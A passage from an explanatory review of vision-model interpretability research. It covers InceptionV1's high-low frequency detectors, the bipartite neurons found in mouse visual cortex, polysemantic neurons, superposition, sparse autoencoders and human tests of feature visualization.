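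Those last examples help explain why the team did not simply call the neurons boundary detectors. The metal and the screen belong to one device, and a watermark isn't an object in the scene. The neurons fire where the texture changes, whether or not an object ends there. The description also implies that they should not fire at a boundary between two equally smooth things, such as a white cup and a plain blue wall, but the team did not report testing this.

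For the third line of evidence, the team drew patterns with one frequency on each side and rotated them through a full circle. They also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, which guarded against a result that held for only one choice of frequencies. Each neuron fired for a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees. The full circle is needed because turning a high-low pattern by 180 degrees swaps its sides, so a different neuron has to detect it. Detectors for plain lines would need to cover only 180 degrees, because a line looks the same upside down.

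This is good evidence about what makes the neuron fire strongly, but it is weaker than the evidence for curve detectors. Nobody sorted photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and the photographs used were those that made the neuron fire most strongly. Weak firing may have other causes that these tests would miss.

### Two ingredients in opposite places

Such a detector could form in at least two ways. An earlier layer might already contain neurons for texture contrasts at particular angles, which layer 3a then combines. Or the earlier neurons might respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, and the detector's orientation might come from the positions at which it takes input from each kind.

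The weights support the second explanation. For neuron 3a:110, most of the strongest connections from the previous layer, conv2d2, come from two groups of channels. One group excites the neuron on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the opposite. The same two groups feed into all the high-low frequency detectors, with the spatial pattern rotated to match each detector's orientation. One group responds to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones.

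A person sorting weights by eye can see groups that aren't there, so the team also used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simple components. Write W(c, p) for the weight from channel c at position p to one detector. The approximation is

W(c, p) ≈ h(c) × H(p) + l(c) × L(p)

The lists h and l give each channel's weight in the first and second components, and all the detectors share them. Each detector has its own maps, H and L, which show how each component affects it at each position. Only the maps can have negative entries, so the channels in a component all act in the same direction, and the maps alone determine whether they excite or inhibit the detector.

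If the earlier layer had 100 channels and each detector read a 3 by 3 neighborhood, fifteen detectors would have 15 × 900 = 13,500 weights. The factorization would describe them with two shared lists of 100 numbers and two 3 by 3 maps per detector, for a total of 200 + 15 × 18 = 470 numbers.

The evidence is what the two components respond to, since a procedure told to find two components will return two whatever the weights are. The team made an optimized image for each component, and one showed a generic fine texture and the other a generic coarse one. They then showed both components drawn patterns of a single frequency, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. One component responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the responses mostly didn't depend on the angle of the pattern.

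The maps H and L are nearly opposite, so where a detector gives the high-frequency component a positive weight, it gives the low-frequency component a negative one.

A small example shows how this works. Let a detector look for fine detail on the left and smoothness on the right, using weights of 1 and −1:

activation = high on the left − high on the right − low on the left + low on the right

If the high-frequency signal is 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and the low-frequency signal is the reverse, the sum is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.6. The mirror image gives 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −1.6, which the network replaces with zero. A uniform fine texture gives 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.

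The response also depends on how much the sides differ. If the left side is only moderately detailed, with a high-frequency signal of 0.6 and a low-frequency signal of 0.4, the sum drops to 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.0. The white cup against the blue wall gives zero, because both sides are equally smooth.

The real wiring is more complicated, because InceptionV1 passes the output of conv2d2 through a bottleneck with a small number of channels before it reaches these neurons. The team multiplied together the weights into and out of the bottleneck, and acknowledged that the bottleneck may be one reason the components came out so cleanly. This is less of a concern because the components look similar in networks without the bottleneck. For connections reaching back a further layer, to conv2d1, the team left out the steps that replace negative values with zero. They called this a poor approximation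 of the network's behavior that still gives a reasonable idea of how one layer influences another.

Channel 181 of conv2d2 is itself a detector of texture contrast, but its weights to 3a:70 resembled those of an ordinary high-frequency channel, perhaps because it responds more strongly to fine patterns. The channel seemed at first to contradict the account because it might have contributed its own orientation to 3a:70. In that case, its weights should have formed a positive stripe down the middle.

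The weights also explain why the detailed side of the optimized images contains only greens and magentas. The high-frequency component responds slightly to bright shades of those colors. The colors are probably a side effect of the channels that detect fine detail, but someone who saw only the images might have mistaken them for part of what the neurons detect.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, cites the detectors as an example of a family of rotated copies that arises without anyone designing it. Gorton also notes that researchers no longer favor studying individual neurons, because many now think networks represent features with combinations of neurons. High-low frequency detectors fit both views, since each detector is a single neuron built from two features that are themselves combinations of neurons.

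### What the next layer does with them

The detectors connect strongly to neurons in 3b for boundaries, bumps, lines, curves and a few textures. The team ranked the 3b neurons by the overall size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Of the top twenty, eight help detect boundaries of some kind.

Neuron 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries, receives excitation from edge detectors, color-contrast detectors, detectors for the ends of lines and high-low frequency detectors. A change in texture is another clue that one object ends and another begins. The side with more detail can be either one, because the neuron has positive weights from the detectors for both arrangements. In the toy example, adding the outputs of the two opposite detectors gives 1.6 for either arrangement and 0 for a uniform texture.

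Negative weights can be useful too. Neuron 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, has negative weights from high-low frequency detectors whose firing would mean that the object is interrupted where it should be continuous.

All of this comes from reading weights, and nobody measured the effect. Hamblin and colleagues showed in their pruning experiments that a connection with large weights can still have little effect. The figure of eight in twenty is also hard to interpret without knowing how common boundary neurons are in 3b. If they made up 40 percent of the layer, we would expect eight by chance.

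A search found no experiment that switched these neurons off, in InceptionV1 or any other network, though one would be easy to run. If the account is right, silencing all fifteen should reduce 3b:345's activation most at boundaries where the two sides differ in texture but not in color or brightness. It might change little at ordinary boundaries, because the other cues would remain. The effect on the network's output is harder to predict and could be close to zero.

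### The same neurons in other networks

The team found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, a 50-layer network with connections that skip some layers. These were individual neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. Each network had its own family of them covering the full circle of orientations, although the exact orientations differed.

| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
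| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Depth is the layer's position divided by the total number of layers. The agreement in depth is striking for such different networks, but it makes sense if the detectors need a few layers of texture processing first and help find object boundaries soon after. Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency component in opposite places. The networks therefore appear to build the detectors in the same way, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between pictures.

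However, Schubert and colleagues did not report how many networks or layers they searched without success. The networks in which they found the detectors all learned from photographs, and photographers often leave the background out of focus, so the detectors may partly reflect how people take pictures. A version of AlexNet trained on the Places dataset, which contains photographs of scenes instead of objects, had candidate detectors for three orientations. This is weaker evidence than a full family of detectors, and it doesn't rule out the effect of blur, because photographs of scenes contain blur too. The team acknowledged that the detectors might not arise in a network trained on an artificial dataset.

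Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, looked for the same distinction in ResNet-18, a smaller network. They collected the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and added an equal number of random ones. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer, to tell the two groups apart. The probe worked better on intermediate layers than on the earliest and latest ones.

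A probe might succeed merely by detecting boundaries, so Konz and colleagues trained another one to distinguish the same photographs from ones that excite InceptionV1's boundary and curve detectors. It was right about 75 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the layer. The test set contained only 20 images, so 75 percent means 15 correct answers, and guessing would get at least that many about one time in fifty. The result is encouraging, but a larger test set would have made it much more convincing.

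They also removed up to 10,000 of the training images that had contributed most to the probe's outputs, about 8 percent of the training set, and retrained the networks. The probes did as well as before, so ResNet-18 evidently doesn't learn the distinction from a small set of images.

These results support a weaker claim than the one about InceptionV1. Probes limited to a few channels did much worse than probes trained on the whole layer, so ResNet-18 may spread the information over many neurons. Average probe accuracy was also highest in the third of the network's four main stages, deeper than where Schubert and colleagues found individual detectors. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, and removing groups of neurons picked out by probes has had inconsistent effects.

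### The mouse experiment

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar kind of neuron in living mice. The researchers came across it unexpectedly while studying how much an image can change before a neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, stops responding strongly.

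Textbooks describe two main kinds of neuron there. A simple cell fires for an edge at a particular place and angle. A complex cell also fires for an edge at a particular angle, but the exact place matters less. Both respond to differences in brightness.

The experiment took two days for each group of neurons. On the first day, awake mice saw 5,100 grayscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained convolutional networks to predict every neuron's response to any image. All the neurons shared three convolutional layers, and each neuron had its own weights for turning the layers' output into a prediction. Other parts of the model corrected for eye movements, running and pupil size.

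A living neuron doesn't respond identically each time it receives the same image, so no model can predict its responses perfectly. The researchers therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation that this variation allows. For example, a correlation of 0.5 with a maximum of 0.7 gives a score of about 0.71. The median score across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice was also about 0.71, measured on photographs that the model had not seen in training.

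Because the model is an artificial network, feature visualization works on it. The researchers used it to make each neuron's most exciting image, with brightness and contrast held fixed. They then searched for 20 images that differed as much as possible while still exciting the neuron, by minimizing

(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r, 0) − λ × (smallest distance between any two images)

Here r is the predicted response to the most exciting image, rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, and λ sets the weight given to variety. The first term is zero once every image's predicted response reaches 85 percent of r. The second term rewards distance between the two most similar images. If it rewarded the average distance instead, the images could form a few tight clusters.

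As expected, this procedure produced nearly identical images for simulated simple cells and stripes at different positions for simulated complex cells. Some real neurons resembled one or the other. For many, though, one part stayed the same in all 20 images, while the other looked like different pieces cut from a single sheet of texture. Ding and colleagues call these neurons bipartite.

On the second day, the researchers found the same neurons again and showed the images to the mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the average response to each neuron's 20 varied images was 75 percent of its response to the most exciting image. The model had predicted 85 percent. The difference is too large to be noise, so the model somewhat overestimated how much variation the neurons tolerate. But the neurons did respond strongly to images that differed greatly from one another, as the model had predicted.

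Several further experiments on living neurons tested whether the two parts really matter:

| Images shown to the mice | Average response |
| --- | --- |
| Most exciting image with random changes | 55% of the response to the varied images |
| Photograph patches similar to the most exciting image | 63% of the response to the varied images |
| One texture filling the whole area | 31% of the response to the varied images |
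| The fixed part combined with pieces of texture | 86% of the response to the varied images |
| Most exciting image without its fixed part | 74% of the response to the whole image |
| Most exciting image without its textured part | 33% of the response to the whole image |

The random changes and the photograph patches are useful controls because both were closer, pixel by pixel, to the most exciting image than the varied images were, yet they excited the neurons less. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change, not just any small change. The difference between 31 and 86 percent is the best evidence for two separate parts, since a neuron that detected only a texture would have responded well when the texture filled the whole area.

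Another possibility was that the varied images looked alike to a mouse because its vision is blurry. To test this, the researchers took two of the images for each neuron and tried to tell which one the mouse was seeing from the activity of the surrounding neurons. For the median neuron, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two-part structure also appeared with a different model design, and in separate recordings made with electrodes instead of a microscope.

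For many of these tests, the researchers chose neurons whose exciting images varied a lot, so the results may be stronger than they would be for a typical neuron. They repeated the test on neurons chosen at random from those that the model predicted reasonably well, and report that the findings held.

### Texture boundaries in the mouse

The two parts usually differ in frequency, which links these neurons to high-low frequency detectors. The textured part had a higher typical frequency than the fixed part in about 77 percent of neurons and a lower one in about 5 percent. "High" is relative here. In the drawn patterns that the researchers used next, one cycle of a high-frequency pattern covered roughly 6 to 16 degrees of the mouse's view, while a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees of a person's.

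To test whether the neurons respond to boundaries, the researchers used photographs of birds in which people had marked every pixel as bird or background. They ran more than a million pieces of these photographs through the model and kept the 100 that excited each neuron most. In these pieces, the boundary between bird and background tended to line up with the boundary between the neuron's two parts. The alignment was clearly better than for random pieces in 51 percent of neurons and clearly worse in 5 percent.

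They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with striped patterns, keeping the outlines. Some images had one pattern throughout. In others, the two regions differed in frequency, orientation or both. For 99.1 percent of neurons, the image that excited them most contained a boundary. The regions on either side differed only in frequency for 39.2 percent of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 percent and in both for 38.3 percent.

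The figure of 99.1 percent is less dramatic than it sounds, because chance alone would produce about 75 percent. Three of the four equally numerous kinds of image had boundaries. The breakdown by kind is more informative. Boundaries with a frequency difference scored above the 25 percent expected for each kind, while those with only an orientation difference scored slightly below it. This supports the idea that the neurons respond specifically to changes in frequency.

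The experiments on birds and stripes used the model rather than the mice. The model had predicted the neurons' responses to the synthesized images fairly well, so its predictions deserve some trust, but the evidence about boundaries is less direct than the evidence about the two parts.

### How far the parallel goes

In their discussion, Ding and colleagues describe a close parallel between the neurons they studied and high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. They report no experiment on an image classifier. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), they wrote that similar patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks, and that this suggested universal visual representations. The published abstract does not include this.

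The two kinds of neuron also differ in ways that their shared description leaves out. In InceptionV1, the high-frequency and low-frequency components have nearly equal and opposite weights. In the mouse, removing the textured part reduced the response much more than removing the fixed part. The mouse neurons also need a particular pattern on the low-frequency side, but respond to many pieces of the same texture on the high-frequency side. Schubert and colleagues did not look for this difference between the two sides in InceptionV1. Running the mouse procedure on the fifteen neurons in 3a would show whether they have it.

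The researchers also examined connections between mouse neurons, using a dataset that combines activity recordings with wiring reconstructed from electron microscope images. They found that across the 706 connected pairs formed by 19 neurons, the receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation in the image than the sending one. The increase was slightly larger than for neurons whose branches passed close together without connecting. Because this result concerns tolerance for variation rather than frequency, it doesn't show that the mouse builds its neurons by placing high-frequency and low-frequency inputs side by side, as InceptionV1 does.

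Even so, the parallel is good evidence that sensitivity to a change in frequency is not peculiar to one network. Several classifiers learned it through gradient descent on labeled photographs, and something similar appears in mice, whose visual systems developed without such training. Photographic blur is also less likely to be the whole explanation, since the mice had not grown up looking at photographs. Detecting texture boundaries is probably just useful to a visual system.

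None of this shows that InceptionV1 relies on its fifteen detectors to classify objects. Studying mouse neurons can't establish how the network's classifications would change if 3a:136 were silenced. Earlier behavioral studies found that mice can use texture to separate an object from its background, but Ding and colleagues also did not silence the bipartite neurons to test whether the animals lost that ability.

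## What did the images show about neurons that respond to unrelated things?

Unlike high-low frequency detectors, many neurons deeper in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* gave the example of 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Olah and colleagues later listed its triggers as cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic.

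Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem when trying to read an algorithm from a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone can't show which of them matter.

### One cue or two?

A neuron that fires for cats and cars may respond to something they have in common. A cat's eyes and a car's headlights, for example, are both side-by-side pairs of shiny round things. If 4e:55 detected such pairs, it would be an ordinary neuron that people had described badly. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that neurons in the same layer do often respond to several concepts that look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros.

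Photographs can't easily show whether 4e:55 responds to cats and cars separately or to something they share, such as shiny pairs, because each photograph shows the whole cat or the whole car. Optimized images can help. When the program optimized several images with a diversity term, some showed cats or foxes and others showed cars. If the neuron responded only to shiny pairs, adding whiskers wouldn't raise its activation, and the images would probably show pairs of bright discs. Olah and colleagues saw the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and concluded that the neuron was not responding to a subtle shared feature.

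This is good evidence that a shared cue isn't the whole explanation. A recognizable cat head needs several parts in the right places, and so does a car front, so the neuron must receive input about parts that only cats have and parts that only cars have. But a shared cue might still account for most of the neuron's activation. Suppose a pair of shiny objects adds 3 to the activation, whiskers add 1 and a radiator grille adds 1. The diverse images could still show a cat with whiskers and a car with a grille, even though three quarters of each response would come from the shared cue.

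Hamblin and colleagues found a way to test whether one cue or two separate cues drive a neuron's responses to cats and cars. Their pruning method keeps only the connections that the neuron needs to respond to chosen images. Pruning for cats should preserve the response to cars if one cue drives both responses, and destroy it if the cues are separate.

The test used a version of AlexNet trained to have few strong connections. To find candidates, the researchers collected the 300 image patches that most excited each neuron and checked whether the whole layer's activations for those patches fell into distinct groups. A neuron that fires strongly for patches its layer represents differently is probably polysemantic. One such neuron responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

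Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once for the terriers and once for the cylinders, keeping between 50 and 0.5 percent of the connections. As they removed more connections, each circuit lost its response to the other group well before it lost the response it was meant to preserve. The two circuits shared most of their connections in the first layer, which detects edges and colors, and diverged after that. As a control, they split the mixed patches randomly in half and pruned for each half, which produced two nearly identical circuits. A second neuron, which responds to monkey faces and written text, also split into two circuits.

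This is stronger evidence than the pictures because it comes from changing the network. But training the network to use a few strong connections may have made the pathways easier to separate, and the neurons weren't a random sample. The test also can't show whether two things are unrelated. For example, AlexNet's circle detector used separate connections for arcs at different rotations, even though those arcs belong to one shape. Calling a neuron "polysemantic" therefore depends on both how the network behaves and a human judgment about which things belong together.

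### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1's dog-head detectors also combine separate pathways for a single concept. ImageNet has about a hundred dog categories, and the network has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit across four layers in which one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other at each step, and both then excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

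A toy version shows what the inhibition does. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place:

L′ = max(0, L − R), R′ = max(0, R − L), dog head = L′ + R′

A clear left-facing head (L = 1, R = 0) gives 1, and so does a clear right-facing one. If the evidence for both directions is equally strong, the result is 0. A simpler detector could add up eyes, snouts and fur wherever they appeared, but it would also fire for a jumble of parts. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more sophisticated detector.

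The positions of the weights fit this account. Neurons that respond to a head with a neck receive excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the regions of positive weight extend from the center in different directions for the two orientations, so the snouts meet at the same point.

Olah and colleagues named the neurons using optimized images and photographs, and based the rest of their account on reading the weights. They mention more direct pathways that bypass the left and right neurons, so the circuit is only part of how the network detects heads. They planned to test their account in a later article by editing weights.

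The closest test is an edit Olah described in his talk, which removed a right-facing head detector. The result supports the claim that the right-facing pathway affects the answer, but it provides little evidence about the mutual inhibition. Deleting only the inhibitory weights would test that. In the toy version, equal evidence for both directions would then give 2 instead of 0.

### A car detector that feeds dog detectors

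One circuit in *Zoom In* begins with a car detector, 4c:447. Its three strongest inputs from the previous layer are neurons whose images show car windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights are positive for windows near the top of the area the car detector covers and for wheels near the bottom, which matches the layout of an upright car.

The weights from 4c:447, a car detector, spread its signal over a number of neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, although that layer could have contained another car detector. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixing is in some sense deliberate. Mixed neurons might be unavoidable if cars and dogs were hard to tell apart, but the network had already separated them.

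This account also comes from images and weights. Olah and colleagues did not measure how much of the car detector's behavior would remain if it had only those three inputs.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, looked for the car circuit with a program instead of by eye. For a neuron m in one layer and a neuron n in the next, the program computes

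score(m, n) = average over images of |activation of m| × (gradient of n's activation with respect to m)

The score is high when m is active on the chosen images and a small change in m would change n. The program picks the neurons in each layer with the highest total scores. Given 100 photographs of cars and set to pick five neurons per layer, it found all four neurons that Olah's team had named, along with others that respond to cars. The two methods aren't fully independent, since the gradient depends on the weights, but the program also uses the neurons' activity on real photographs.

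Rajaram and colleagues then tested the car circuit in the ordinary InceptionV1. They ran the network on images of sports cars and replaced the activations passing along the circuit's paths with those from a photograph of a banana. This changed the network's output more than doing the same to circuits chosen by weight size, by connection to the output categories, or at random. So a group of neurons that includes the ones named from images does affect how the network classifies cars. They did not isolate the original four neurons, test whether the car detector needs its window input, or trace the car signal into the dog neurons.

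A second experiment also suggests that large weights are a poor guide to which connections matter. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on images that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pajamas. When they cut a circuit that their program had found for one object, the network got worse at recognizing the categories containing that object. For instance, without its sports-car circuit, the network responded to an image of a sports car and a loafer by giving roughly equal probability to every category that included a loafer. Cutting neurons chosen by the size of their weights had almost no effect. This agrees with Hamblin and colleagues' finding, but it isn't a direct test of the original car circuit, because Olah's team looked at weights only after finding a neuron whose image showed a car.

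A newer method could test the connections themselves. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska et al. (2026) erase an object from a photograph, fill the gap with plausible background and run a vision transformer on the result. They then restore the original activations only along the connections in a proposed circuit. An equivalent test for 4c:447 would be to erase a car, restore the activations only along the connections for windows, body and wheels, and see whether the detector fires.

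### More features than neurons

Olah and colleagues explain the car signal's odd route with what they call superposition, the idea that a layer can store more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons instead of a single neuron. This works as long as the features that share neurons seldom appear together.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and has to pass on three features. A spaniel sets (A, B) to (1, 0), a husky sets it to (0, 1) and a car sets it to (1, 1). The next layer can recover all three:

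spaniel = max(0, A − B)

husky = max(0, B − A)

car = max(0, A + B − 1)

In the next layer, a car gives 0 for spaniel, 0 for husky and 1 for car, while a spaniel gives 1, 0 and 0. Someone studying neuron A alone would see it fire for both spaniels and cars and would call it polysemantic, although the next layer's outputs always distinguish the two.

Superposition causes an error when an image patch contains a spaniel and a husky but no car. The two dogs together also produce (1, 1), which the next layer processes as a car. If each of the three features appears independently in 1 percent of patches, this error occurs in about one patch in 10,000, while real cars appear in one in 100. If each feature appears in half of all patches, the error occurs in one patch in eight. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare.

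Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They built small networks that squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then try to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimize Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure interference, or how much one feature affects the reconstructed value of another.

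The ReLU can remove some of this interference. Suppose three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that the overlap between any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the last two into 0. If two features are present, each with a value of 1, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1, and the ReLU does not correct this.

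The trained network had five features to store and only two numbers to store them in. When features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When features were rare enough, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had numbers, however rare they were. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

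The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation for them. Two features may share a neuron simply because they often appear together. Training may also mix features even when the layer has enough neurons for all of them, especially if the features are rare and the mixing does little harm. The essay still describes superposition as a likely cause of much of the mixing, and it gives no confirmed case of another cause in a real network.

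The car circuit isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations. The weights show a signal passing from one neuron to many, but to call this superposition in the strict sense, researchers would also have to show that the later layer represents more features than it has neurons.

### Finding the combinations

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the right combinations. *Feature Visualization* tried random combinations and found that their images often made sense, though less often than the images for single neurons. In 2017, its authors had almost no idea how to choose better combinations.

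Sparse autoencoders are one way to separate the unrelated things a neuron responds to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many readable features from a small language model. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the first five layers of InceptionV1, which Olah's team had already catalogued neuron by neuron.

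Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one position in an image. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a fixed combination of neurons, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present (never below zero), and b is a constant. The autoencoder learns the directions, and the rule for computing the f values, by minimizing

(squared error of the approximation) + λ Σ fᵢ(x) × (length of dᵢ)

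The second term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term includes the length of each dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

In the two-neuron example, a car produces activations of (1, 1). If the autoencoder can use only the directions of the two individual neurons, it needs both, each with a value of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. A single direction of length 1 halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), reproduces the same activations with one feature of value 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If cars appear often enough, the autoencoder will learn this direction without labels for cars.

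The researcher decides in advance how many features the autoencoder may use. Gorton allowed two features per neuron in the first layer, four in the next two layers and eight in 3a and 3b. The large number of features is therefore not in itself evidence of superposition.

Gorton trained on 5 billion activations, sampled from ten positions in each ImageNet image. The sampling favored positions with strong activations, because most positions show background and produce little activity. To save computation, Gorton used only one of the parallel branches of filters in each of layers 3a and 3b. The curve detectors are concentrated in the branch chosen for 3b.

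### The missing curve detectors

Gorton tested the curve features with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as Cammarata's team had done for the neurons. Some features closely matched the ten known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the neurons covered. The original finding held up, but the list of neurons was incomplete because it couldn't include features spread over several neurons.

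Some neurons that had been hard to describe also contribute to interpretable features. Olah's team had been unable to categorize neuron 44 in conv2d1, the second layer. It is the neuron most involved in a feature for a gradual change from light to dark, and it also contributes to features for such changes in other directions, for color contrast and for edges. Neuron 376 in 3b responds to boundaries, but more strongly when one side is fur. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

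The clearest example is 3b:359, one of the double curve detectors. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single features rose.

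That supports the view that the neuron combines two separate features. It also shows that the answer depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

Gorton's own list is incomplete too, because an autoencoder trained on one branch can miss features that depend on several. Gorton originally studied single branches because a feature would probably stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. In a later version of the paper, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of 3b together and found many features that seemed to spread across them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in the branch used for the main results.

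### What the autoencoders left untested

Gorton's paper uses optimized images and drawn curves to show what makes the features activate. Photographs sampled at random from ten ranges of activation help check that the features respond to the same thing when they activate only weakly. Gorton did not ablate any features or measure their effect on later layers, so the paper's causal evidence covers only the inputs that activate them.

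The paper calls itself a "very early report" and gives examples instead of measuring how many features are readable. It compares the features with the most similar neurons but not with random combinations of neurons, which often look readable too. This objection is weakest for the curve features, because a random combination would be unlikely to respond to curves of one missing orientation across many radii.

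A simple way to test whether later layers use one of the new curve features would be to subtract fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the layer's activations, which removes that feature and leaves the others in place. If later layers use it, removing it should weaken the response of circle detectors in 4a to circles containing an arc at that feature's orientation, and should have less effect on their response to arcs at other orientations.

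Researchers have since continued this work on InceptionV1 and extended it to other vision models, including CLIP. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder that limits how many features can be active at once, and reports examples of superposition across layers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers several newer kinds of model and tests whether changing features can steer the images that Stable Diffusion generates. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a network that classifies aircraft, warns that a feature may have no causal influence on what the model does, even when the images that most activate it look coherent.

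## Do the images tell people what makes a unit fire?

Nearly every unit described so far got its name from someone who looked at an optimized image and guessed what the unit detects. Researchers checked a few of these guesses in other ways. To measure how good such guesses are in general, a group in Tübingen, Germany, showed people a unit's images and asked them to predict how the unit would behave.

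*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a measure that suits these experiments:

utility of an explanation = P(correct prediction with it) − P(correct prediction without it)

An image can look full of meaning and still have a utility of zero, if people who never saw it predict just as well.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a chosen channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strongly activating one. In two conditions, people also saw reference images for the same channel. These were optimized images made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in one condition,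 and other photographs with extreme activations in the other. A third condition had no reference images.

People chose correctly 82 percent of the time with optimized images and 92 percent with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had meant only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt surer of their answers. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

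These percentages are easier to compare after allowing for lucky guesses. Suppose people know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess at random between two options in the rest. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so 82 percent means k = 0.64 and 92 percent means k = 0.84. The optimized images clearly help. So far there is only a mild doubt about their usefulness, which is that looking through a dataset is simpler and works better.

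The photographs may have helped more partly because the pictures people chose between were also photographs. If a unit responds to dog snouts, many of its top photographs will also show lawns and collars, and a person could choose correctly by matching the lawns. An optimized image contains less of this incidental material, which is supposed to be its strength.

A second experiment compared ways of presenting the images. When people saw only one strongly activating image, as readers of many articles do, accuracy fell to 65 percent for an optimized image and 73 percent for a photograph. By the same calculation, people shown one optimized image knew the answer in only 30 percent of trials. People who already knew about feature visualization, or at least about convolutional networks, did not do significantly better than people who didn't.

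The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte worried in 2015 that the units shown in publications might be exceptions. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared units hand-picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, with units chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that low scores come mainly from badly chosen units.

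### Covering part of a photograph

In response to comments on that experiment, the same group, Zimmermann and colleagues, designed a causal test. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and covered part of it with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. They tried every position and kept the copy whose square lowered the activation most and the copy whose square lowered it least. People saw both copies, along with nine reference images, and were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

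Someone who knows what causes an effect should be able to predict what happens when the cause is removed. If a unit fires for dog heads, covering the head should matter more than covering the tail. Asking people to predict such effects is a fair test of the claim that optimized images separate causes from things that merely accompany them. The two copies come from one photograph, so matching the lawn no longer helps unless the lawn drives the unit.

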